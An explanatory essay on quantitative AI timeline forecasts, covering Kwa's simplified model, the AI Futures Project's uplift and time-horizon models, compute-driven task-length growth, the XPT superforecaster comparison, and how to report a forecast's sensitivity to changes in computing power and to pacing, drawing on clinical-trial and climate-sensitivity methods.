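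Kwa found it hard to make the model produce late dates. The median date is still 2034 when β is 0.9, and slow automation delays it to 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6. A median later than 2036 requires high values of both β and 1/v. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

That seems too strong for a model Kwa built and wrote up in about 15 hours. A critic said it was implausible to be so confident of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain. He did make three assumptions that lean towards later dates: AI never automates everything, automated tasks can't stand in for the ones left to humans, and METR's time horizon doesn't grow faster than exponentially. Another assumption leans towards earlier dates, because in his first equation unlimited computing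 power would make progress infinitely fast however few researchers there were.

### Why labour's share hardly matters

In Kwa's model, changing labour's share of the returns hardly moves the forecast date, because labour and computing power are both growing quickly. This may be surprising, because people who disagree about AI timelines often disagree about which of the two limits research.

With middle values, the number of human researchers doubles in the first year and automation multiplies their effective labour by another 1.4, so effective labour grows 2.8-fold. Computing power grows 2.6-fold. Research output depends on a weighted average of the two growth rates, so the weights make little difference when the rates are nearly equal. Output grows 2.38-fold a year if labour's share is 12% and 2.42-fold if it is 35%. The balance also lasts in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, with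 computing power per human or AI coder staying roughly constant.

Labour can still be important. With middle values, α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of the tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only 2.6. With a share of 35%, the same automation would multiply output by 4.3.

The result also depends on the path of computing power, which Kwa's model fixes in advance. If computing power stopped growing in January 2026, research output would at first grow by about 10% a year with a labour share of 12%, and by about 33% with a share of 35%, so the share would matter a great deal. A reader who knew only that labour's share has a modest effect could easily misapply that finding to a world with a chip embargo.

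### A model with 33 parameters

Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.

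The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length the forecaster thought an Automated Coder would need. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation in calendar time shows how much a forecast can depend on whether doubling times shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months. If every later doubling takes just as long, ten doublings take 55 months and twenty take 110. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 36 months, twenty take 48, and even an infinite number would take only 55. Disagreement about whether coding needs a horizon of a month or a century can therefore change the date by years if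 the doubling time is constant, but hardly affects it if each doubling is 10% shorter.

The effect of changing one parameter depends on the rest of the model. According to the AI Futures Project, switching to a plain exponential trend while keeping Daniel Kokotajlo's other values delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, as seen in recent data, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030.

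The doubling time had a large effect in that test, about four years, but it seems to have had a much smaller one on Kokotajlo's main forecast, in which doublings get easier. In April 2026, he reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the same update, he cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one and added data from new AI systems. All the changes together moved his median by only about a year and a half.

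Changing the equations can matter as much as changing the inputs. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about five years later than its previous model did. The group attributes about two of those years to a smaller boost from partial automation, and one each to slower growth in computing power and staff, new parameter values, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments. The smaller boost partly reflects the correction of a mistake. The old model had implicitly assumed that improvements never get harder to find, and varying its parameters would not have exposed this.

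### Fewer parameters, and better ones?

Kwa considered the time horizon too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier. He suggested measuring "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. The AI Futures Project adopted a version of this idea in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It has three parameters: the current uplift for coding, the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, five months and 20, respectively.

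Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. The alternative values below all come from the same post, and each row changes one number:

| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from staff surveys at Anthropic | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is only 1.04 | April 2030 |

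The required uplift was the hardest input to estimate when the model used time horizons, but here a large change to it delays the forecast by less than four months. Current uplift matters far more, and better measurements could narrow it down. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. The inputs still interact. If current uplift is 1.04, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by a year instead of six months.

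The project also built a version that extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was reassured that the uplift, revenue and time horizon versions gave him nearly the same date. This is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. It also says Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

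These are the median dates for an Automated Coder from successive versions:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians hide a large difference in spread. In August, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, while Lifland's was October 2070.

By November the AI Futures Project had turned to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It forecast that this would arrive in 2027, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR then guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.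 Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.7, the speed-up that the project used in its model.

In METR's sensitivity check, the 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. With the same 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be between about 1.1 and 2.5.

The project's forecast also changed with how much evidence it used. The median of February 2027 came from simulated futures that matched only the November speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in the remaining futures. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also investigated why such a rapid speed-up had been so unlikely in their model, but could not firmly conclude whether the parameters or the equations were the cause.

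### Why task length might follow computing power

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both take the path of computing power as given. A November 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker examines what happens if that path changes. Its central claim is that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing power grew at half the rate, the time horizon would too.

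Let Y be the time horizon, C the computing power used for training, E the computing power used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the usual economic model of research, with experiments as the only input. Writing g for a growth rate, the argument goes like this:

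1. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so effective compute grows at g_A + g_C. If γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon for 1% more effective compute, then g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For g_A to be steady, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast, so λ × g_E = β × g_A. Algorithms therefore improve at the rate g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. With inputs growing as fast as they do now, it takes only months to get most of the way to this steady rate.
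3. If companies divide their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting gives g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and computing power each grew at a roughly constant rate. That is possible only if γ was constant too. If it stays constant, g_Y is a fixed multiple of g.

The forecast depends on γ staying constant, which can't be established from past data. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so any increase in the time horizon should come from computing power alone. On logarithmic plots of time horizon against computing power, the points fell close to straight lines with similar slopes, though they levelled off a little at the top. The researchers call this evidence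 consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The estimated γ was 0.454. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute would therefore make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. At the trend of one doubling every seven months, that increase equals ten or eleven months of progress, close to the fixed-requirement model's result for a tenfold jump.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that computing power would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Those assumptions produce the delays already mentioned for month-long tasks, four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%.

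They then varied the assumptions. When they added human researchers to the second equation, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting γ fall as computing power rises had a much larger effect. This change, which matches a bend barely visible in a chart of past models, lengthened the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

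### If software can speed up its own improvement

The second equation leaves out AI labour because it counts only experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which better AI builds better AI ever faster without more chips. Their forecast therefore applies only until such a process begins.

Forethought's model holds computing power for experiments constant and makes research labour proportional to the quality of the software. Forethought estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

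One can put AI labour into the second equation and see what happens to the proportional rule. Suppose AI does all the research work, its labour is proportional to effective compute, and w is the weight on labour as opposed to experiments. The steady rate in step 2 then becomes

g_A = (λ/β) × g / (1 − w × λ/β).

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues quote estimates of about 0.67 for w and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, algorithms would improve 2.6 times as fast as computing power grows, compared with 0.95 times as fast if only experiments counted. Halving the growth of computing power would still halve the growth of the time horizon in the long run. But progress would speed up considerably while AI took over the work, so milestones could arrive on time or early even if computing power grew more slowly.

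If w × λ/β is greater than 1, there is no steady rate. Each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with a fixed stock of chips, so the proportional rule no longer applies. The quoted estimates give 0.64, but they are based on little data, so the true value could be above 1.

Events since the paper appeared count against leaving AI labour out. METR found that growth in training compute couldn't explain Anthropic's speed-up, though 凤凰网 notes that the public report omits the evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. By late 2026 AI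 appears to contribute a lot to research, so the delays of four and seven years are best read as what a slowdown in computing power would do if AI contributed little.

### When a model and its users disagree

Forecasters can supply a model's inputs and still reject its output, as happened with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI and other risks. Some of the questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the tournament's answers into the model to see what dates it would produce.

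The Direct Approach first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train transformative AI. Epoch AI extrapolates from how language models improve with scale to find the point at which a human judge would have to read a text about as long as a scientific paper to tell a model's writing from an expert's. The Direct Approach then projects spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and counts transformative AI as having arrived once the available effective compute exceeds the requirement.

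| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms, in orders of magnitude | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, when asked directly | | 3.75% | 16% |

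Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference in dates than any other input. At 9% a year, spending grows less than sixfold in 20 years. At 60%, it would grow about 12,000-fold if nothing capped it. The starting level hardly mattered. The superforecasters put it at $35 million and Epoch AI put it at $60 million, a gap that less than a year of growth would close on Epoch AI's inputs.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves had put it at 3.75%. The model's figure was 54% among those who answered both sets of questions, so the gap isn't due to different people answering each set. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that the same exercise with an older model by Ajeya Cotra gave about 35%, so the gap isn't peculiar to one model either.

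Part of the gap comes from different definitions of transformative AI. The survey defined it as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% above its previous peak. Epoch AI defines it as AI that would bring about a change like the industrial revolution if widely deployed, and its model checks only whether there is enough computing power to train it. Slow adoption, regulation or an energy shortage could keep growth below 15% for decades after that much computing power is available.

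The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave it a 13% chance of existing by 2070. If we treat their medians as one person's forecasts, and assume that 15% growth requires such AI, then they gave a 29% chance of that growth by 2070 if the AI exists by then (3.75% divided by 13%). They therefore differed from the model in two ways. They doubted that the AI would exist, which accounts for the drop from 53% to 13%, and they doubted that it would transform the economy so fast, which accounts for the further drop to 3.75%.

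The direct answers also have problems. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance to growth above 15% by 2100 but 3.75% by 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts gave 10% and 16%. Hadshar also reports that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. People who had thought carefully about the question would probably not have contradicted themselves.

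Results since then have counted against the superforecasters' doubts about AI's abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than simple trend extrapolation, which the Direct Approach relies on.

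Their inputs were too low as well. The forecast of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024 was probably out of date when they made it, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022. After Epoch AI raised its own estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress and made some other revisions, the model's median moved to 2029.

A good record for trend extrapolation over three years doesn't show that it works over fifty. The institute found no relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, and most of the superforecasters would presumably have rejected the model's compute requirement, though they weren't asked about it. The model also doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong. Forecasters who build such models usually adjust for this. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead's version of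 the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he reduced it to 60% because the model seemed too confident.

The model's 53% is a more credible estimate than 13% of the chance that AI capable of transforming the economy will exist by 2070, and it is probably too low. Neither 53% nor 3.75% is a good estimate of the chance of a year of 15% growth, because the model doesn't estimate economic growth and the direct forecast of 3.75% relies on doubts about AI's abilities that events have undermined. The superforecasters also doubted that AI would change the economy quickly, which is still a reasonable view and one that many economists share. Multiplying the model's 53% for the technology by the superforecasters' 29% for its effect on growth gives about a 15% chance of such a year.

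## How should the sensitivity of a timeline be reported?

Changing an input produces a new curve, but most readers see only a number that summarizes the difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the dates in Cotra's older model by decades. To compare that with a finding about computing power, a reader would need to know how large a "modest" change is and which point on the curve moves by decades.

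### One timeline, several answers

Suppose an expert describes her timeline as ten equally likely futures and gives the wait for the milestone in each, in years. She does this for the baseline and again for ten times the computing power:

| Future | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 60 | Never | Never |
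| Ten times | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 30 | Never |

In the first five futures, effective compute is still growing tenfold a year when the milestone arrives, so the jump saves one year. In the later futures, growth has slowed or stalled, and the same jump saves much more time. In the ninth, the milestone arrives only because of the extra chips.

| Measure | Baseline | Ten times | Change |
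|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the chance reaches 50% | 12 years | 11 years | 1 year, or 8% |
| Wait until the chance reaches 80% | 60 years | 20 years | 40 years, or 67% |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 40% | 40% | None |
| Chance of arrival within 20 years | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Chance that it ever arrives | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

All of these figures are correct. Someone who wanted computing power to look unimportant could quote the first row or the third, and someone who wanted the opposite could quote the second. (With a smooth curve, the change within ten years would be small rather than exactly zero.)

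A shift in years is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how long the forecast wait was. One year is a third of a three-year wait and 8% of a twelve-year one. A percentage accounts for the length of the wait, but if an expert expects computing power to save the same number of years on every milestone, a percentage makes her seem to think it matters less for distant ones.

Someone with a deadline needs to know the change in probability by that date. However, as *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* points out, a comparison at one date doesn't show the effect at other dates, where it may be different or even reversed. Extra chips could bring the earliest arrivals forward and still delay later ones, for example if an early accident led governments to restrict AI.

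Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare how long patients go without getting worse. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* describes a lung cancer trial whose designers expected the drug pembrolizumab to raise the median time before the disease progressed from 4.3 months to 6.6. The actual medians were 4.3 and 4.5 months. But the hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' risk from moment to moment, was 0.75, which many readers would take to mean a 25% lower risk. The two groups' curves were intertwined for the first four months, so no single ratio could describe the difference.

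The right measure depends on the decision. In *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19*, Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2020) recommend comparing the percentage of patients who die by a set date, because the aim is to prevent deaths, not to postpone them by a day. For time in hospital they recommend averages, since saving half a day per patient frees 50 bed days for every 100 patients. A ministry that needs a law in place by 2035 should ask how the chance of arrival by 2035 changes. A university deciding how many more translators to train may care about the average number of years left before arrival.

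### When the milestone may never arrive

The expert's average wait is infinite in both rows, because she thinks the milestone may never arrive. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe an average that avoids this by counting time only up to a chosen limit. If we count every wait longer than 30 years as 30, her average falls from 17.4 years in one row to 14.1 in the other, a drop of 3.3 years. With a limit of 50 years, the drop is 7.3 years, so anyone who reports this measure has to state the limit.

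A median remains finite as long as "never" has less than half the probability, but it doesn't show how likely "never" is. If the expert had also answered "never" for the eighth baseline future, her median would still have moved by one year. A similar problem arises with some cancer treatments, where a small share of patients survive for a very long time. Damuzzo, Agnoletto and colleagues (2019) note in *Analysis of Survival Curves* that medians can't reveal this group, and that two oncology societies have added corrections for it to their systems for rating treatments.

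A forecast has no median date if the milestone has a more than 50% chance of never arriving. If an expert gives the milestone a 45% chance of ever arriving on the baseline and a 55% chance with ten times the computing power, she has a median date only in the second case. The change in her median therefore can't be expressed in years, even though her probability rose by only ten percentage points.

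The problem gets worse when the dates assume that the milestone arrives. In the baseline row, eight futures reach the milestone, half of them within 9 years. With ten times the computing power, nine futures reach it, half of them within 11 years. Extra computing power seems to delay the milestone by two years, even though it doesn't lengthen the wait in any of the table's futures, because the second group includes a late arrival that never reaches the milestone in the baseline. For a similar reason, Kahan and colleagues advise against comparing only the patients who survive in each arm of a trial.

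The safest course is to show both curves in full. *An approach to trial design and analysis* recommends a single graphic that plots two groups' survival curves against time, along with three measures of the difference between them. A similar chart for an AI timeline would show both curves, with the gap between them plotted underneath. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the shift at two or three quantiles, the change in probability by one fixed date, and the chance of "never" under each condition.

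### Is there a standard unit?

Climate scientists have a standard figure, the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. In the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the chapter *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C.

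The definition includes changes in clouds and water vapour but excludes the slow response of the ice sheets. It also excludes any feedback that would alter the amount of carbon dioxide, because the condition fixes that amount. The model question about computing power similarly rules out anything that would alter the path of computing power. A second measure, the transient climate response, is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year until it doubles, which takes 70 years. The best estimate is only 1.8°C, because the oceans have not finished warming by then. Forster and colleagues note that neither figure directly gives the warming in a realistic scenario.

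Warming per doubling is a useful unit because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds a similar, though not constant, amount of warming. He, Kramer and colleagues (2022) found in *State-dependence of CO2 Forcing and its Implications for Climate Sensitivity* that the immediate heating effect of a doubling grows by about 25% with each doubling, mainly because the upper atmosphere cools. They estimate that this alone raises the warming per doubling by 15–20%. If the first doubling caused 3°C of warming, the second would cause about 3.5°C.

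"Years saved per tenfold increase in computing power" would range from months to years, depending on how fast effective compute was already growing. It would vary far more than the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which doesn't depend in this way on how soon the next doubling was due.

The figure would also depend on the milestone, because Whitfill and colleagues found that the same slowdown in computing power delays harder tasks by more years. The baseline for AI timelines also changes. Climate scientists always measure from the pre-industrial level, while some AI forecasters moved their median dates by more than a year within a few months in 2026.

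Forecasters could probably agree on a standard condition more easily than on a standard number. Climate modellers run the same experiments on their different models. In one, carbon dioxide quadruples instantly, which is as unrealistic as chips appearing overnight, and in another it rises by 1% a year. AI forecasters could likewise agree on one sudden and one gradual change in computing power and publish full curves for both. Whitfill and colleagues have moved towards this with a web application that converts any path of computing power into a forecast of METR's time horizon.

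### Computing the shift person by person

Three experts give median dates for a milestone, first on the baseline and then with ten times the computing power:

| | Baseline | Ten times | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Ben | 2040 | 2030 | 10 years |
| Carla | 2060 | 2059 | 1 year |
| Median of the column | 2040 | 2030 | 1 year |

The median date moves ten years, from 2040 to 2030, but the median of the individual shifts is one year. Reporting the change as "ten years" would present Ben's opinion as the group's.

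One figure can even show an earlier date while the other shows a delay. If Ana had said 2031 and Carla 2061 when assuming ten times the computing power, the median date would still have moved nine years earlier, although two of the three experts expected a delay.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that the median of the differences generally isn't the difference of the medians. The two are equal if everyone shifts by the same amount. The paper adds that they are also equal if everyone keeps the same rank, but Ana, Ben and Carla keep their order and the two figures still differ. Keeping the order guarantees only that the difference of the medians, here ten years, is the shift of the person in the middle, Ben.

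The same work recommends the difference of medians when a policymaker must give a treatment to everybody or to nobody, because only the overall results matter then. That argument doesn't apply to experts' dates, because these are opinions about one shared future and the reader wants to know how much the experts think computing power would change that future.

Averages don't have this problem. The average date moves four years, which is also the average shift, although Ben accounts for ten of the twelve years in the total. But an average is no use if anyone answers "never". A median shift can still be used, because a move from "never" to a date counts as larger than any number of years.

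Organisers can compute individual shifts only if each person answers both questions. *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect* (2024) shows that researchers who observe each person under just one condition can estimate the average effect but not the median individual effect.

The percentages also need to be reported separately for each forecaster. Counting from the start of 2027, Ana's wait falls by 33%, Ben's by 77% and Carla's by 3%. Ana's and Carla's percentages differ even though their waits fall by the same number of years.

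### Folding a condition back into the overall forecast

The law of total probability combines conditional timelines into an overall one, year by year. If the expert with ten futures thought there was a 10% chance of a tenfold rise in computing power, her overall probability of arrival within 20 years would be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80%, or 62%. She would read the median off the combined curve. She can't include a forecast that assumes a magic change, because such a change has no useful probability.

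In December 2026, a panel of Swift Centre forecasters estimated how long deliberate "pacing", or slowing, of AI development might delay an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They gave a 19% chance of a delay of at least a year, and also gave probabilities for delays of at least one, six and 24 months. Oscar reports the results in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, written for Macroscopic Ventures, which commissioned the panel.

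Oscar combined these answers with the AI Futures Project's November timelines, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. For each author's curve, he drew a delay at random from the panel's pooled forecast and added it to the arrival date. This made the median date 7 to 9 months later.

That is close to the average delay in the pooled forecast, about 8 months, and twice the median delay of about 4 months. When a timeline rises in a straight line, each month of delay lowers the curve by the same amount, so the average delay determines how far the median moves. Long delays therefore have a large influence even though they are unlikely, and the forecasters disagreed about them most. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow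 down too.

### If pacing depends on the timeline

Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether the milestone is due soon or much later. An invented example shows how much this matters. The milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 months, so the median is 25 months away. There is a 20% chance overall of a 20-month delay. Only the way that chance is divided between early and late arrivals changes from row to row:

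| Chance of delay if due in the first 25 months | Chance of delay if due in the last 25 months | Median moves back by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0 months |
| 10% | 30% | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 20% | 4 months |
| 30% | 10% | 5 months |
| 40% | 0% | 5.7 months |

The average delay is four months in every row. Delaying an early arrival can push it past the median, but a late arrival is already past it. The estimated shift of 7 to 9 months is therefore too low if pacing is more likely on short timelines, and too high if it is more likely on long ones.

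Short timelines are more alarming, which strengthens the case for pacing, but long ones give governments time to pass laws. Oscar expects the second effect to be larger, though he left it out of the calculation. The panel's answers also suggest this. Four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month, four gave 55–70%, and the lower group tended to have the shortest timelines. The AI Futures Project's timelines are also very short, so the lower group's estimates may suit them better than the pooled ones. Some forecasters also thought that existing measures had ensured a month of delay, which the baseline may already include. The true shift is therefore probably somewhat less than 7 to 9 months.

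The choice of measure also matters. In Oscar's example, a forecaster's probability that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% to about 40% once she allows for pacing. For a researcher choosing a project that would produce results in 2029, that doubling matters more than an eight-month shift in the median.

Oscar also warns against adding risk estimates carelessly. If accidents lead governments to slow AI down mainly in the most dangerous worlds, the worlds without pacing are safer than average. A forecaster who estimates the risk by imagining a typical world where nobody slows down, then applies that estimate to every future without pacing, will get a total risk that is too high.

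### A reporting table

Clinical researchers call a precise definition of the effect they want to estimate an estimand. Kahan and colleagues list its five parts: the treatments compared, the patients, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of later events such as a patient's death. A conditional forecast needs much the same information, along with the chance that the condition will come true. Here is how the organisers of an invented survey might report their results:

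| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Machines somewhere can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |
| Exact condition | At midnight on 1 January 2028, every organisation's AI computing power changes to ten times its baseline level, or to a tenth of it, and stays at that multiple. Nobody caused the change. |
| What is held fixed | The past, and that morning's researchers, funding, data, software, trained models and laws. People then respond freely but can't alter the path of computing power. |
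| Baseline | Computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The median expert gives a 25% chance by 2034, 50% by 2042 and 75% by 2070. The average chance of "never" is 12%. |
| Ten times the computing power | The median individual shift is 2 years earlier, and the median cut in the wait is 15%. The average chance by the end of 2035 rises from 30% to 37%, and "never" falls to 10%. |
| A tenth of the computing power | The median individual shift is 4 years later, and the median increase in the wait is 27%. The average chance by the end of 2035 falls from 30% to 21%, and "never" rises to 17%. |
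| Spread across people | Of 60 experts, the middle half expect the milestone 1 to 5 years earlier with ten times the computing power and 2 to 10 years later with a tenth. Nine expect no change either way. |
| Probability of the condition | None, because this is a magic change. Readers should not fold the result into an overall forecast. |
| Known weaknesses | Only 15% of the people invited took part. Those who saw the tenfold question before the baseline gave a median shift of 3 years, and the others gave 1.5. The organisers excluded five more people who rejected the premise. |
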